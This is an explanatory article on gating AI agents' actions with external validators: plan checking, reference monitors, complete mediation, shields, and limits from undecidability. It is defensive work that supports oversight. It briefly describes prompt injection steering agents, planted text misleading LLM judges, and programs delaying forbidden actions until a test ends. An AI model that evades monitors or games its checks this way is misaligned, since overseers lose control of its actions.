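# Checking an AI agent's plans with external validators before it acts

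## What a plan validator is and how it gates an agent

A plan validator is a program that checks a proposed course of action against a written set of requirements and accepts or rejects it. The term comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Researchers now apply the idea to AI agents. A generative model proposes an action, such as cancelling a booking, changing a server's settings or moving a robot arm, and separate software holds the action at a point called the gate until it passes a check.

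The validator runs outside the model. It can be a formal verifier, which proves that a plan obeys a rule in every case its description of the world allows; a rule engine, which checks each request against fixed conditions; or a simulator, which tries the action on a copy of the environment. In all three, a person or a program has to write the rules beforehand, and the validator can stop only the actions sent through it.

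### How an agent acts, and why instructions are weak assurance

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for verifying agents' plans, describes an agent as a model with a set of tools and an environment, such as an airline's database. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run one function with given arguments, such as "cancel reservation RES123". Ordinary software runs the function, which changes the database, and returns the result as text that the model uses to produce the next call. The record of calls, arguments and results is the execution trace. Since the model's output has no effect until software carries it out, a gate can always intervene before a call runs.

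Operators usually state their rules in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the task. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that such text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, follow an instruction planted in an email or web page (a prompt injection), or, if another company supplies it, favour that company's products. Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis of agents, adds that untrusted text can override the rule meant to govern it, because the model receives both as one stream of input, and that neither careful wording nor training fully prevents this.

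Small error rates also accumulate when nobody is attacking. Suppose that an agent keeps to the rules at any one step with probability p, and that this probability is constant and independent from step to step. The chance of n clean steps in a row is then pⁿ. For p = 0.999 and n = 1,000,

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = e^(1000 × ln 0.999) ≈ e^(−1.0005) ≈ 0.368.

If each step of a 1,000-step run independently has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a violation, about 37 percent of runs finish without one. That share rises to about 90 percent at 99.99 percent per step and falls to roughly one run in 23,000 at 99 percent. If p is the chance of avoiding a violation at each step, the chance of a clean run drops to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 693 steps for p = 0.999 and about 6,930 for p = 0.9999.

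*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes from this relation that when step accuracy is already high, a small gain lets a model complete much longer tasks. Its experiments also show that real models' step accuracy changes during a task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, so pⁿ overestimates the chance of success. Self-correction raises that chance, but it helps more with a faulty draft than with a payment that has already been sent.

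If every relevant action must pass through a gate that blocks all violations of a given rule, the agent can't break that rule, however unreliable it is. Its reliability still affects how much work gets done, because the gate blocks a less reliable agent more often.

### Plans, specifications and soundness

A plan is a sequence or branching programme of actions that an agent proposes before carrying it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan more narrowly as a finite sequence of actions with their arguments filled in, each paired with the state of the world just before that action.

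A specification is the formal statement of what plans or actions must satisfy. Some of its clauses concern a single tool. In an example from He and colleagues, a payment tool has the precondition that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and it guarantees that it will return a confirmation number. Other clauses apply to the whole trace. One of their airline rules requires that, before any call that cancels a reservation, an earlier call has checked that reservation and confirmed that the passenger has flown none of its flights. Many systems use temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after what, for rules about order. Dantas and colleagues found it in 13 of their 38 studies.

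A validator is sound if, given its model of the world, it never accepts a plan that breaks the specification. It is complete if it never rejects a plan that satisfies the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. So it is hard to judge whether a gate is useful from the number of violations it blocks. A better measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly without breaking a rule. A program that rejects everything scores zero on this measure when the tasks require action.

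A false accept is a wrong plan or action that the validator passes. Even a sound validator can produce false accepts, because it is sound only relative to a specification and a model of the world. The specification may omit a rule or misstate what its author meant. The description of the tools may also be wrong, so that a function does something its contract does not mention. Ciliberto and colleagues accept both limits for their own system. They write that enforcement cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong, and they list the tools' descriptions of the world among the things users must still trust, along with a small proof checker and the software around it. Soteria partly guards against wrong descriptions, but only after a call has run. It compares the result with what the tool's contract guarantees and aborts the run on a mismatch, because the earlier verification then rests on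 a false premise.

### A worked example with three blocks

The standard way of describing actions for such a check comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gave each action a name, preconditions and effects, and wrote the effects as a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Any fact on neither list stays true. An earlier logical formulation needed separate axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as the positions of the boxes when the robot moves. Planning researchers proposed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) as a common standard in 1998, and its core is the STRIPS notation.

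Take three blocks, A, B and C, a table, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. "Clear" means that nothing rests on a block and that the hand is not holding it. Four actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Put down x | holding x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
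| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

At the start, block C is on block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Suppose an agent proposes six steps: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The plan looks reasonable because it moves C off A and then achieves the two parts of the goal in the order the task states them. The validator starts from the initial state and, at each step, checks the preconditions, then applies the deletions and additions.

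| Step | Preconditions in the current state | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | all hold | holding C; A and B on table; A and B clear |
| 2. Put down C | holds | A, B and C on table; all clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | all hold | holding A; B and C on table; B and C clear |
| 4. Stack A on B | all hold | A on B; B and C on table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| 5. Pick up B | B on table: yes. Hand empty: yes. B clear: **no** | rejected |

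Step 4 deleted the fact that B is clear, and nothing has restored it. The validator stops there and never reaches step 6. Reversing the order repairs the plan. After step 2, the agent would pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) defines this procedure for the best-known PDDL validator. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold in the state where it occurs, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. The first four steps above form an executable but invalid plan, because they leave B on the table. VAL was first used in an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. A later version also checks quantities that change continuously, such as the battery charge of the Beagle 2 Mars lander, which must never fall below a minimum.

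In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With more detailed output, it identifies the failed action and the unmet condition, here "B is clear", but does not choose an action that would achieve it. This feedback can go to a human planner or back to a language model. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop that sends feedback from external checkers back to a language model.

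The same example shows how a sound check can pass a bad plan. If block A is too heavy for the hand, the robot will fail to lift it, but the validator still accepts the repaired plan because none of the four descriptions includes weight. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore describe a plan that passes VAL as correct according to VAL's model.

### Where the check can stand

A verifier can check the whole plan before the agent takes its first action. He and colleagues illustrate this with a plan that looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is 24 or less. The verifier follows every branch, using only what the tools' contracts guarantee about their results, and finds a path that reaches the cancellation without the required check for flights already flown. It rejects the plan before the agent accesses the database. Checking in advance also covers later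 obligations, such as a refund that must follow a cancellation. However, the agent has to commit to a complete plan, with branches for results it does not yet have.

A check at each action avoids that commitment. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor suspends the tool call, computes the state that would follow, and checks that state against the rules. If a rule forbids it, the monitor discards the computed state and returns an explanation to the agent; otherwise the tool runs. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also bases its decision on which earlier message led to the action, so it can stop an email that a prompt injection triggered.

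At that moment, the only information available is the past and one proposed call. In the blocks example, such a gate would let the robot carry out steps 1 to 4 and stop it at step 5, when A is already on B. The robot can easily move the blocks back, but a cancelled reservation may be harder to restore, and He and colleagues warn that an agent can reach a state from which no permitted action finishes the task. Their system therefore verifies the plan first and still checks every call, because the model may depart from its plan.

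The third possibility is to run the actions where they cannot do damage and inspect the outcome before making it real. A robot's actions can run in a physics simulator, and a software agent's can run in a staging area, a temporary copy of the files or data it is changing. The validator can then examine the consequences of a long run of actions, but only as accurately as the simulator or copy reproduces the real system. *Kairos* (2026) points out that staging works for changes to stored data, which software can hold back and discard without anyone outside noticing, but not for a message to another party, which is irreversible once sent. The gate has to delay such an effect until the check is complete, and if the agent needs the reply to continue, the run has to wait as well.

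Dantas and colleagues also count analyzing the trace after the task ends as a form of verification. This is useful for audits, but it cannot prevent harm, so it is not a gate.

### Judges and self-review

Many deployed safeguards use a second language model, called an LLM judge, in place of a validator. The judge receives the proposed action, usually with the rules and some of the conversation, and returns an assessment of whether the action is acceptable. In self-review, the agent's own model makes that assessment. Both methods are easy to set up and need no formal specification, but neither guarantees soundness.

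By the earlier arithmetic, an agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 steps has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. A judge that catches 99 percent of violations, independently of their cause, would raise that chance to about 99 percent. That independence is doubtful because, as *Ring-0 by Default* notes, a model acting as monitor still receives text that the agent controls. The text that misled the agent, or an argument the agent has written, can therefore mislead the judge too. Self-review is even more vulnerable, because the same model is reading nearly the same context.

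Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the nodes of a graph so that no two neighbours shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers in a loop gave worse results than taking its first answer, because it discarded correct solutions. GPT-4 is several generations old, and its scores don't show how well current models would do. But even a better LLM judge would only have a lower error rate on the cases people have tried, whereas a validator's soundness proof covers every plan that the formal model can express.

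Judges are still useful for requirements that are hard to formalise. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a family that wants a suitable hotel. The contract in their example fixes the judge's model and prompt in advance, records its rating of each hotel, and allows a booking only if the recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10. The agent cannot improve a rating by asking again, because a repeated request with the same hotel and evidence returns the recorded rating. The validator then guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but whether the family will like the hotel is still a matter of the judge's opinion.

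### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The gate's design comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered how the US Air Force could let people with different clearances share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. A commercial operating system of the time, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement.

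Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed the second requirement as a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It also listed fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. For an agent, complete mediation means that every action with consequences passes through the gate. Designers can make the gate fail-closed, so that it blocks the action when the validator crashes or times out, or fail-open, so that it lets the action through.

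Modern proofs about agent monitors rely heavily on this condition. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the actions its monitor releases satisfy the contract whatever the model proposes, assuming that the monitor intercepts the relevant effects and interprets them correctly. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) also treats complete mediation as an assumption about deployment, and adds that the idea of a reference monitor does not specify which policy the monitor should enforce.

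Whether the assumption holds depends on how engineers install the gate. A coding agent may make a single declared call, "run this script", and the script may then open network connections. A monitor placed where the agent's software dispatches tool calls covers only what the agent declares, so *Kairos* places its monitor lower down, where data enters and leaves the isolated environment. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes several ways to install its own gate, which take different amounts of work. The easiest is to wrap the framework's tool-calling function and scan the code for direct calls that bypass the wrapper. The scan catches accidental bypasses but misses calls that the code constructs while running or that are made inside third-party libraries. The strongest option uses the operating system's kernel or its network rules so that tool processes can reach only the gate, but it takes more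 work to integrate.

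## What theory says can be checked before an action runs

Checking a plan is usually far easier than finding one. The validator in the blocks example looked at each action only once. If each action has only a few preconditions and effects, checking time grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) places validating classical plans in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input.

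Deciding whether a plan exists is much harder. Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) that Bylander's result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

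The difficulty comes from the number of possible states. A world described by n facts, each true or false, has up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may pass through most of them. Forty switches that behave like a binary counter need 2⁴⁰ − 1 steps, about 1.1 trillion, to get from all off to all on. This is a worst case, and many domains are easier. Ten blocks can stand on a table in about 59 million arrangements, but an agent can turn any arrangement into any other in at most 36 actions by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks.

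This difference is the main theoretical argument for a gate. An unreliable model can do the search, and a short, reliable program can check what it finds. But the check is fast only for some questions. Lin and colleagues show that verifying that a plan is the shortest possible is coNP-complete, because the validator has to rule out every shorter plan. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) covers plans that must also follow from a library of procedures for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Checking such a plan is NP-complete in general, but takes only polynomial time if every procedure fixes the order of its steps. The paper also cites results showing that plans that branch on what the agent knows are even harder to verify, and can require an exponential amount of memory if they contain loops.

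### Rules about "never" and rules about "eventually"

A gate that checks calls one at a time can enforce fewer rules than one that sees the complete plan. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that observes a program's steps and can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". It cannot enforce liveness properties, which have the form "this eventually happens".

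Schneider's example of a safety property is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the first it allows every step, and a file read moves it to the second. In the second it stops the program at any attempt to send and allows every other step.

The argument for the limit has three parts. First, the monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own. Second, a run may end at any moment, so the monitor must stop it as soon as the steps so far break the rule, even if later steps would have corrected the problem. Third, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it will never reject it. So every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

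Schneider's monitor can't enforce the rule that a seller must eventually provide a service that a customer has paid for. However many steps pass after the payment, the next one might provide the service, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the run. Stopping it would also guarantee that the customer gets nothing. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, under which a paid seller may take no action except providing the service, but the seller can obey that rule by taking no action. Similarly, a gate can stop an airline agent from cancelling a reservation without the required checks, but it can't make the agent issue the refund that should follow.

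A deadline turns an "eventually" rule into a safety property, because the rule is broken once the deadline passes. That does not always make the rule enforceable. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing, so it cannot guarantee that a user waits no more than a given number of seconds. It can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps by halting the program before it reaches the limit, but the user may then wait forever.

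A monitor can't enforce confidentiality exactly, because it sees only one run of the program. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending after reading, which also blocks harmless messages.

A monitor that can change the run is more powerful. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions, report to the program that they succeeded, and release them once the series is complete and valid. Databases handle transactions the same way. If every payment needs a confirmation, the monitor holds each payment until its confirmation appears and never releases an unconfirmed one.

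This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. In a valid run that goes on forever, such a rule must be satisfied again and again, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held. The rule "every file that is opened is eventually closed" is not a renewal property when the program uses several files. The program may always open a new file before closing the previous one, so at least one file is always open even though each is eventually closed.

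The monitor must also be able to fake the suppressed action. Ligatti and colleagues note that this is impossible for an email if the program needs the real reply. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to gates on agents' tool calls. Ray assumes that a call takes effect as soon as the gate allows it and that the gate must not interfere with a run that obeys the rules. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those where it can tell from the history whether the run is still acceptable. Being able to replace a call with a different one does not let the gate enforce any more properties. Whether a gate can enforce the payment rule therefore depends on whether the payment system lets the payment wait.

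### When the proposed action is a program

So far each step has been a simple operation such as sending a message. A coding agent can instead submit a script, and the gate then has to check everything the script might do. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that, for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples of such properties for agents: whether a program uses only approved interfaces, and whether it stays within its refund limit.

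No checker can determine for every script whether it ever deletes the customer database. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. For any program M and input, we can write a script that runs M on that input, isolated from the database, and then deletes the database if M finishes. This script deletes the database exactly when M halts, so a checker that was right about every such script would solve the halting problem.

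*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short script that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper appeared in November 2026. Running the script for a million steps reveals no violation, but this doesn't prove that the next step is safe. No checking procedure can certify every safe script, although running an unsafe one for long enough will eventually expose the violation.

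A second construction shows that every sound checker must reject, or leave undecided, some safe program not much longer than the checker. The program searches for a certificate, issued under the checker's rules, that declares it safe, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. A sound checker can never issue that certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. So the program keeps searching and never performs the forbidden action, which makes it safe, but the checker cannot approve it.

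These results leave several ways to get a sound check, each of which gives something up:

- **A restricted language.** If programs can have only a limited number of states, or no loops, a checker can examine every possible run. The agent can then no longer write every program.
- **Conservative rejection.** The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe. It rejects the others, including some that are harmless.
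- **A proof from the author.** With proof-carrying code, whoever submits a program also supplies a proof of its safety, and the gate only has to check the proof. Safe programs without a proof stay out.
- **A time limit.** If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can decide whether it misbehaves by running it in isolation for T steps.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a long time. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within the limit, its prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore use nearly all the allowed time on that program. In the worst case, checking the code beforehand is no faster than running it in a sandbox, and a checker that is always faster must sometimes make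 a mistake or decline to answer.

The share of safe programs that a conservative checker rejects depends on the programs. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, the checker accepted a small model of a program only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never accepted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it accepted fell from 71.9 percent at three states to 47.3 percent at five. Another experiment tested 2.2 million randomly generated programs by running each for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of them. But a program written to defeat a particular test can delay the forbidden operation until the test is over, so this result on random programs gives little assurance about an agent that adapts to its checker.

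Two papers draw wider conclusions from the same theorems. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard, and recommends building systems with guarantees from the start. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar result for general AI, but notes that structural facts about a program, such as its size, remain decidable. A gate can still be sound despite these results, because it checks the proposed actions and doesn't have to predict the model, so undecidability is a problem for it only when an action is itself an arbitrary program.

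### What a domain must provide

A short proof gives the conditions for a sound gate. Let s be the current state, a the proposed action, and Post(s, a) the set of states that could result. The rule divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It can cover the order of actions if the state records the relevant past, such as whether a file has been read. The gate accepts a only if every state in Post(s, a) is acceptable. If the first state is acceptable and all changes go through the gate, then by induction every state in the run is acceptable.

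Each part of this proof requires something of the domain:

1. **A closed set of actions.** The gate must be able to identify a as one of a fixed range of operations. Their arguments can vary, but an operation must not be able to contain arbitrary new behaviour.
2. **Known effects.** The gate must know Post(s, a), or a larger set that contains it. A set that is too large makes the gate reject more than necessary, but a set that is too small makes it unsound.
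3. **A readable state.** The gate must know s, and s must not change between the check and the action.
4. **An expressible rule.** A program must be able to decide, from the information in the state, whether the state is acceptable.
5. **Complete mediation.** If some actions bypass the gate, the step from one state to the next no longer follows.

In Ray's email and payments assistant, the fourth condition can fail while the others hold. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is easy to check because the gate only has to keep a running total. But enforcing a ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients requires deciding whether a text contains personal data. Only a fallible judge can do that, so the proof covers the rule only as the judge applies it.

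Ray tested what happens when the operator demands a low error rate from such a judge, using 23 models and 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious. With the permitted miss rate set at 5 percent, the calibration method chose thresholds that blocked every instruction for every model, which shows that a judge can meet an error guarantee by letting nothing run. At 10 percent, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the malicious instructions but blocked 78 percent of the harmless ones. The sample was small, and the judges saw the instructions without the context of a real tool call, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

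Even precise rules can be too expressive to analyze. Ray considers whether a set of rules can ever block anything. No algorithm can answer this in general if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. An algorithm can answer it if counters only go up, the rules compare them with fixed limits, and some further restrictions hold. These restricted rules can still express spending caps, quotas, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

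The table applies the five conditions to seven domains.

| Domain | Closed set of actions | Known effects | Readable state | Expressible rule | Complete mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | Yes | If only accepted plans run |
| Database transactions | If limited to fixed operations | Yes, for stored data | Yes, with locking | Yes, for stored data | If no other route reaches the data |
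| Access permissions | Yes | Yes: access granted or refused | Yes | Yes, for who may use what | Depends on installation |
| Program code | **No**, in a general language | **No**, in general | Partly | Often, but undecidable for whole programs | If the code runs in a sandbox |
| Robot motion | Yes: motor commands | Within error bounds | Through imperfect sensors | For distance, speed and force | At the motor controller |
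| General shell commands | **No** | **No** | Partly | For files and network addresses | Only at operating-system level |
| Persuasion or free text | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No**, for effects on readers | Yes |

Classical planning meets the conditions because whoever writes the planning problem defines the world as well as the actions. Database transactions come closest to meeting them in practice, because the database can test new records against the rules before anyone else can read them. The test doesn't cover effects outside the database, such as a letter that another program sends in response to a committed record.

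The gate can soundly enforce access permissions by comparing each request with a list of who may use what. The check covers access but not content, so an agent with permission to edit a file can fill it with nonsense and still pass.

A shell command can start any program on the machine, and its effects depend on configuration files, network replies and other running programs. Schneider noticed the same difficulty with the ban on sending, because a system may offer many ways to send a message and the rule holds only if its author has found them all. An operator can restore a sound check by replacing the shell with a short list of commands with fixed effects, or by enforcing the rule in the operating system.

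Free text fails every condition except mediation, which it meets because a gate can hold every message until a check passes. The gate can also soundly enforce rules about the text itself, such as a length limit, a list of approved addresses, or a ban on sixteen-digit numbers. But the rule that matters may be that the message must not mislead or pressure its reader. Whether it does depends on what the reader believes, which the gate cannot observe, and on how words affect people, which nobody has reliably catalogued.

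### Shields and fallback controllers

The proof above does not resolve a problem that arises with robot motion. The gate accepts an action if the next states are acceptable, but an acceptable state can still leave no way to avoid a violation. In an office system the gate can always refuse an action and nothing happens, whereas a moving robot keeps moving when the gate refuses a command.

Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per turn. Each turn, the controller can raise the speed by 1, keep it or brake, and the cart then moves at its new speed. Braking lowers the speed by 2 on a dry floor but by only 1 on a slippery floor, and never below 0. The controller does not know in advance whether the floor will be dry or slippery. The only rule is that the cart must not hit the wall.

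At speed 2 with five free squares ahead, the controller proposes to speed up to 3. The cart would move three squares, leaving two free before the wall, so a gate that checks one step ahead accepts. The controller then brakes on a slippery floor, and the cart moves two squares at speed 2, leaving none. It brakes again, the speed falls to 1, and the cart hits the wall. Once the gate had accepted the speed-up, no later decision could guarantee safety.

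A shield solves this by computing beforehand which states are recoverable. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the surroundings then choose the worst result. Let W₀ be the set of all states without a collision. Then repeat the following step:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ from which some action leads only to states in Wᵢ, whatever the surroundings do.

For the cart, the first round removes three states: speed 2 with no free squares, and speed 3 with none or one. From each of these, even braking may end in a collision. The second round removes speed 3 with two free squares, because braking on a slippery floor leads to speed 2 with no free squares, a state the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation stops. The cart needs at least one free square at speed 2 and three at speed 3. The shield permits an action only if every possible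 result is one of the remaining states, so it blocks the proposal to speed up from speed 2 with five free squares.

With finitely many states, the calculation always ends, since each round either removes a state or is the last. If the cart starts inside the final set, there is always at least one permitted action, and permitted actions never lead out of the set. The shield blocks an action only if the surroundings could then force a collision, so it is no stricter than necessary. But like Schneider's monitor, it enforces only a safety property, which a cart that never moves would satisfy.

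*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applies this method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice after the learner makes it. The learner can then explore during training without breaking the rule, as long as the model used to compute the shield includes everything that can happen.

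The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, avoids the need to solve a game by combining a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A switching module lets the complex controller operate as long as the simple one could still bring the system to safety, and switches to the simple one before that stops being true. For the cart, the simple controller could brake. From speed v on a slippery floor, it needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 free squares, which again gives one square at speed 2 and three at speed 3. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so they can use a learned controller as the complex one without analyzing it.

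Both designs depend on a model small enough to analyze. Even 30 on/off variables have more than a billion combinations, although clever representations can often avoid listing them all. Ray adds that agents that use software tools differ from shielded systems in two ways: the arguments of a tool call can take unlimited values, and the rule may depend on the meaning of a text. These differences help explain why runtime monitors for language-model agents, according to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Such a monitor can therefore accept the cart's first mistake.

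### Guaranteed Safe AI and the problem of the world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the wider world. It defines a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the model. Like the shield, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, include too many effects rather than too few.

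Max Tegmark, a physicist who supports this programme, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are. He describes a demonstration in which an automated method extracted the algorithm a neural network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into ordinary code, and proved the code correct for all numbers. This shows that a learned system need not stay opaque. However, addition has an exact definition, and the proof needed no model of the physical world.

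The main objection concerns that model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, a verifier would need accurate data about the initial conditions, which would be very hard to obtain. On this argument, the known-effects and readable-state conditions above both fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a molecule harmless would require understanding human cells in far more detail than anyone does. He supports using formally verified software but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of generally capable AI, partly because systems restricted to verified tools would be less competitive.

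*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers the partial reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting. To guarantee that the pressure in a tank never exceeds a certain level, engineers need to model the valves, the pump and the gas, and can ignore nearly everything else. A guarantee that an AI system will not harm anyone has no similar limit on what the model must include.

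A second reply is that machines can learn the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. The argument rests on earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by the simplification, which would let the guarantee include an allowance for that error. Yu (2026) is more cautious in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. Accurate predictions don't establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through the agent's observations, its memory, and how it evaluates and carries out plans.

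A simple bound shows how accurate a learned model would have to be. Suppose that the verifier proves that, in the model, the chance of a violation during H steps is at most δ. Suppose also that for every state and action, the model's probability for any possible outcome, or set of outcomes, differs from the true probability by at most ε. The errors can add up from step to step, so the guarantee for the real world is

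chance of a violation ≤ δ + Hε.

With δ = 0.01, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 11 percent. With ε = 0.001 it exceeds 100 percent, so the proof guarantees nothing, though the true risk may be much lower. An error of one in a thousand would be excellent for most models of machinery, but it is hard to define for a model of how people react to an argument.

The alternative is a model that includes every outcome that might occur, without assigning probabilities. The errors then do not accumulate, and the guarantee holds as long as the real outcome is always among those included. A robot arm might then have to stay a few centimetres farther from people. But a message to a stranger could cause distress, lead to a bad decision, or start a quarrel with a third person, and a verifier that had to rule out all of these outcomes would block almost every message.

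## Experiments on planning problems with exact checkers

In a planning puzzle, the world model is correct by definition, so a validator such as VAL correctly classifies every plan as valid or invalid. Researchers can therefore use puzzles to measure how much an exact check improves an unreliable AI model's results, and how often newer models still need one.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Many of these experiments use LLM-Modulo, the loop that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a language model with a bank of critics, programs that each check one aspect of a plan:

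1. The language model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translation step, which may also use a language model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. The critics examine the plan.
4. If all the hard critics accept it, the loop stops and returns the plan.
5. Otherwise, a controller collects the objections into one message and asks the model for a new plan.
6. If the loop reaches its budget, a fixed number of rounds, it stops without a plan.

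Hard critics check whether a plan is correct, for example whether every action's preconditions hold, whether the timetable works and whether there are enough resources. VAL can do this for problems written in PDDL. Style critics judge qualities such as whether a plan suits the user's preferences or whether people watching a robot would understand its behaviour. A language model can act as a style critic, but Kambhampati and colleagues rule it out as a hard critic because its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct. A critic's feedback can be a bare "try again", the first error, a list of all errors, or a suggested repair.

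The loop is sound if the hard critics are sound and together cover every requirement. Its completeness depends on the language model, because the critics can't accept a plan that the model never proposes. People help write the critics' rules once for each domain and clarify each new problem, but they don't take part in the loop. Someone who keeps prompting a model until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

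### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose that each proposal is right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With an exact checker, the chance of getting a right plan within five tries is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Ten tries raise it to 97 percent. The wrong proposals cost computing time, but none of them gets through.

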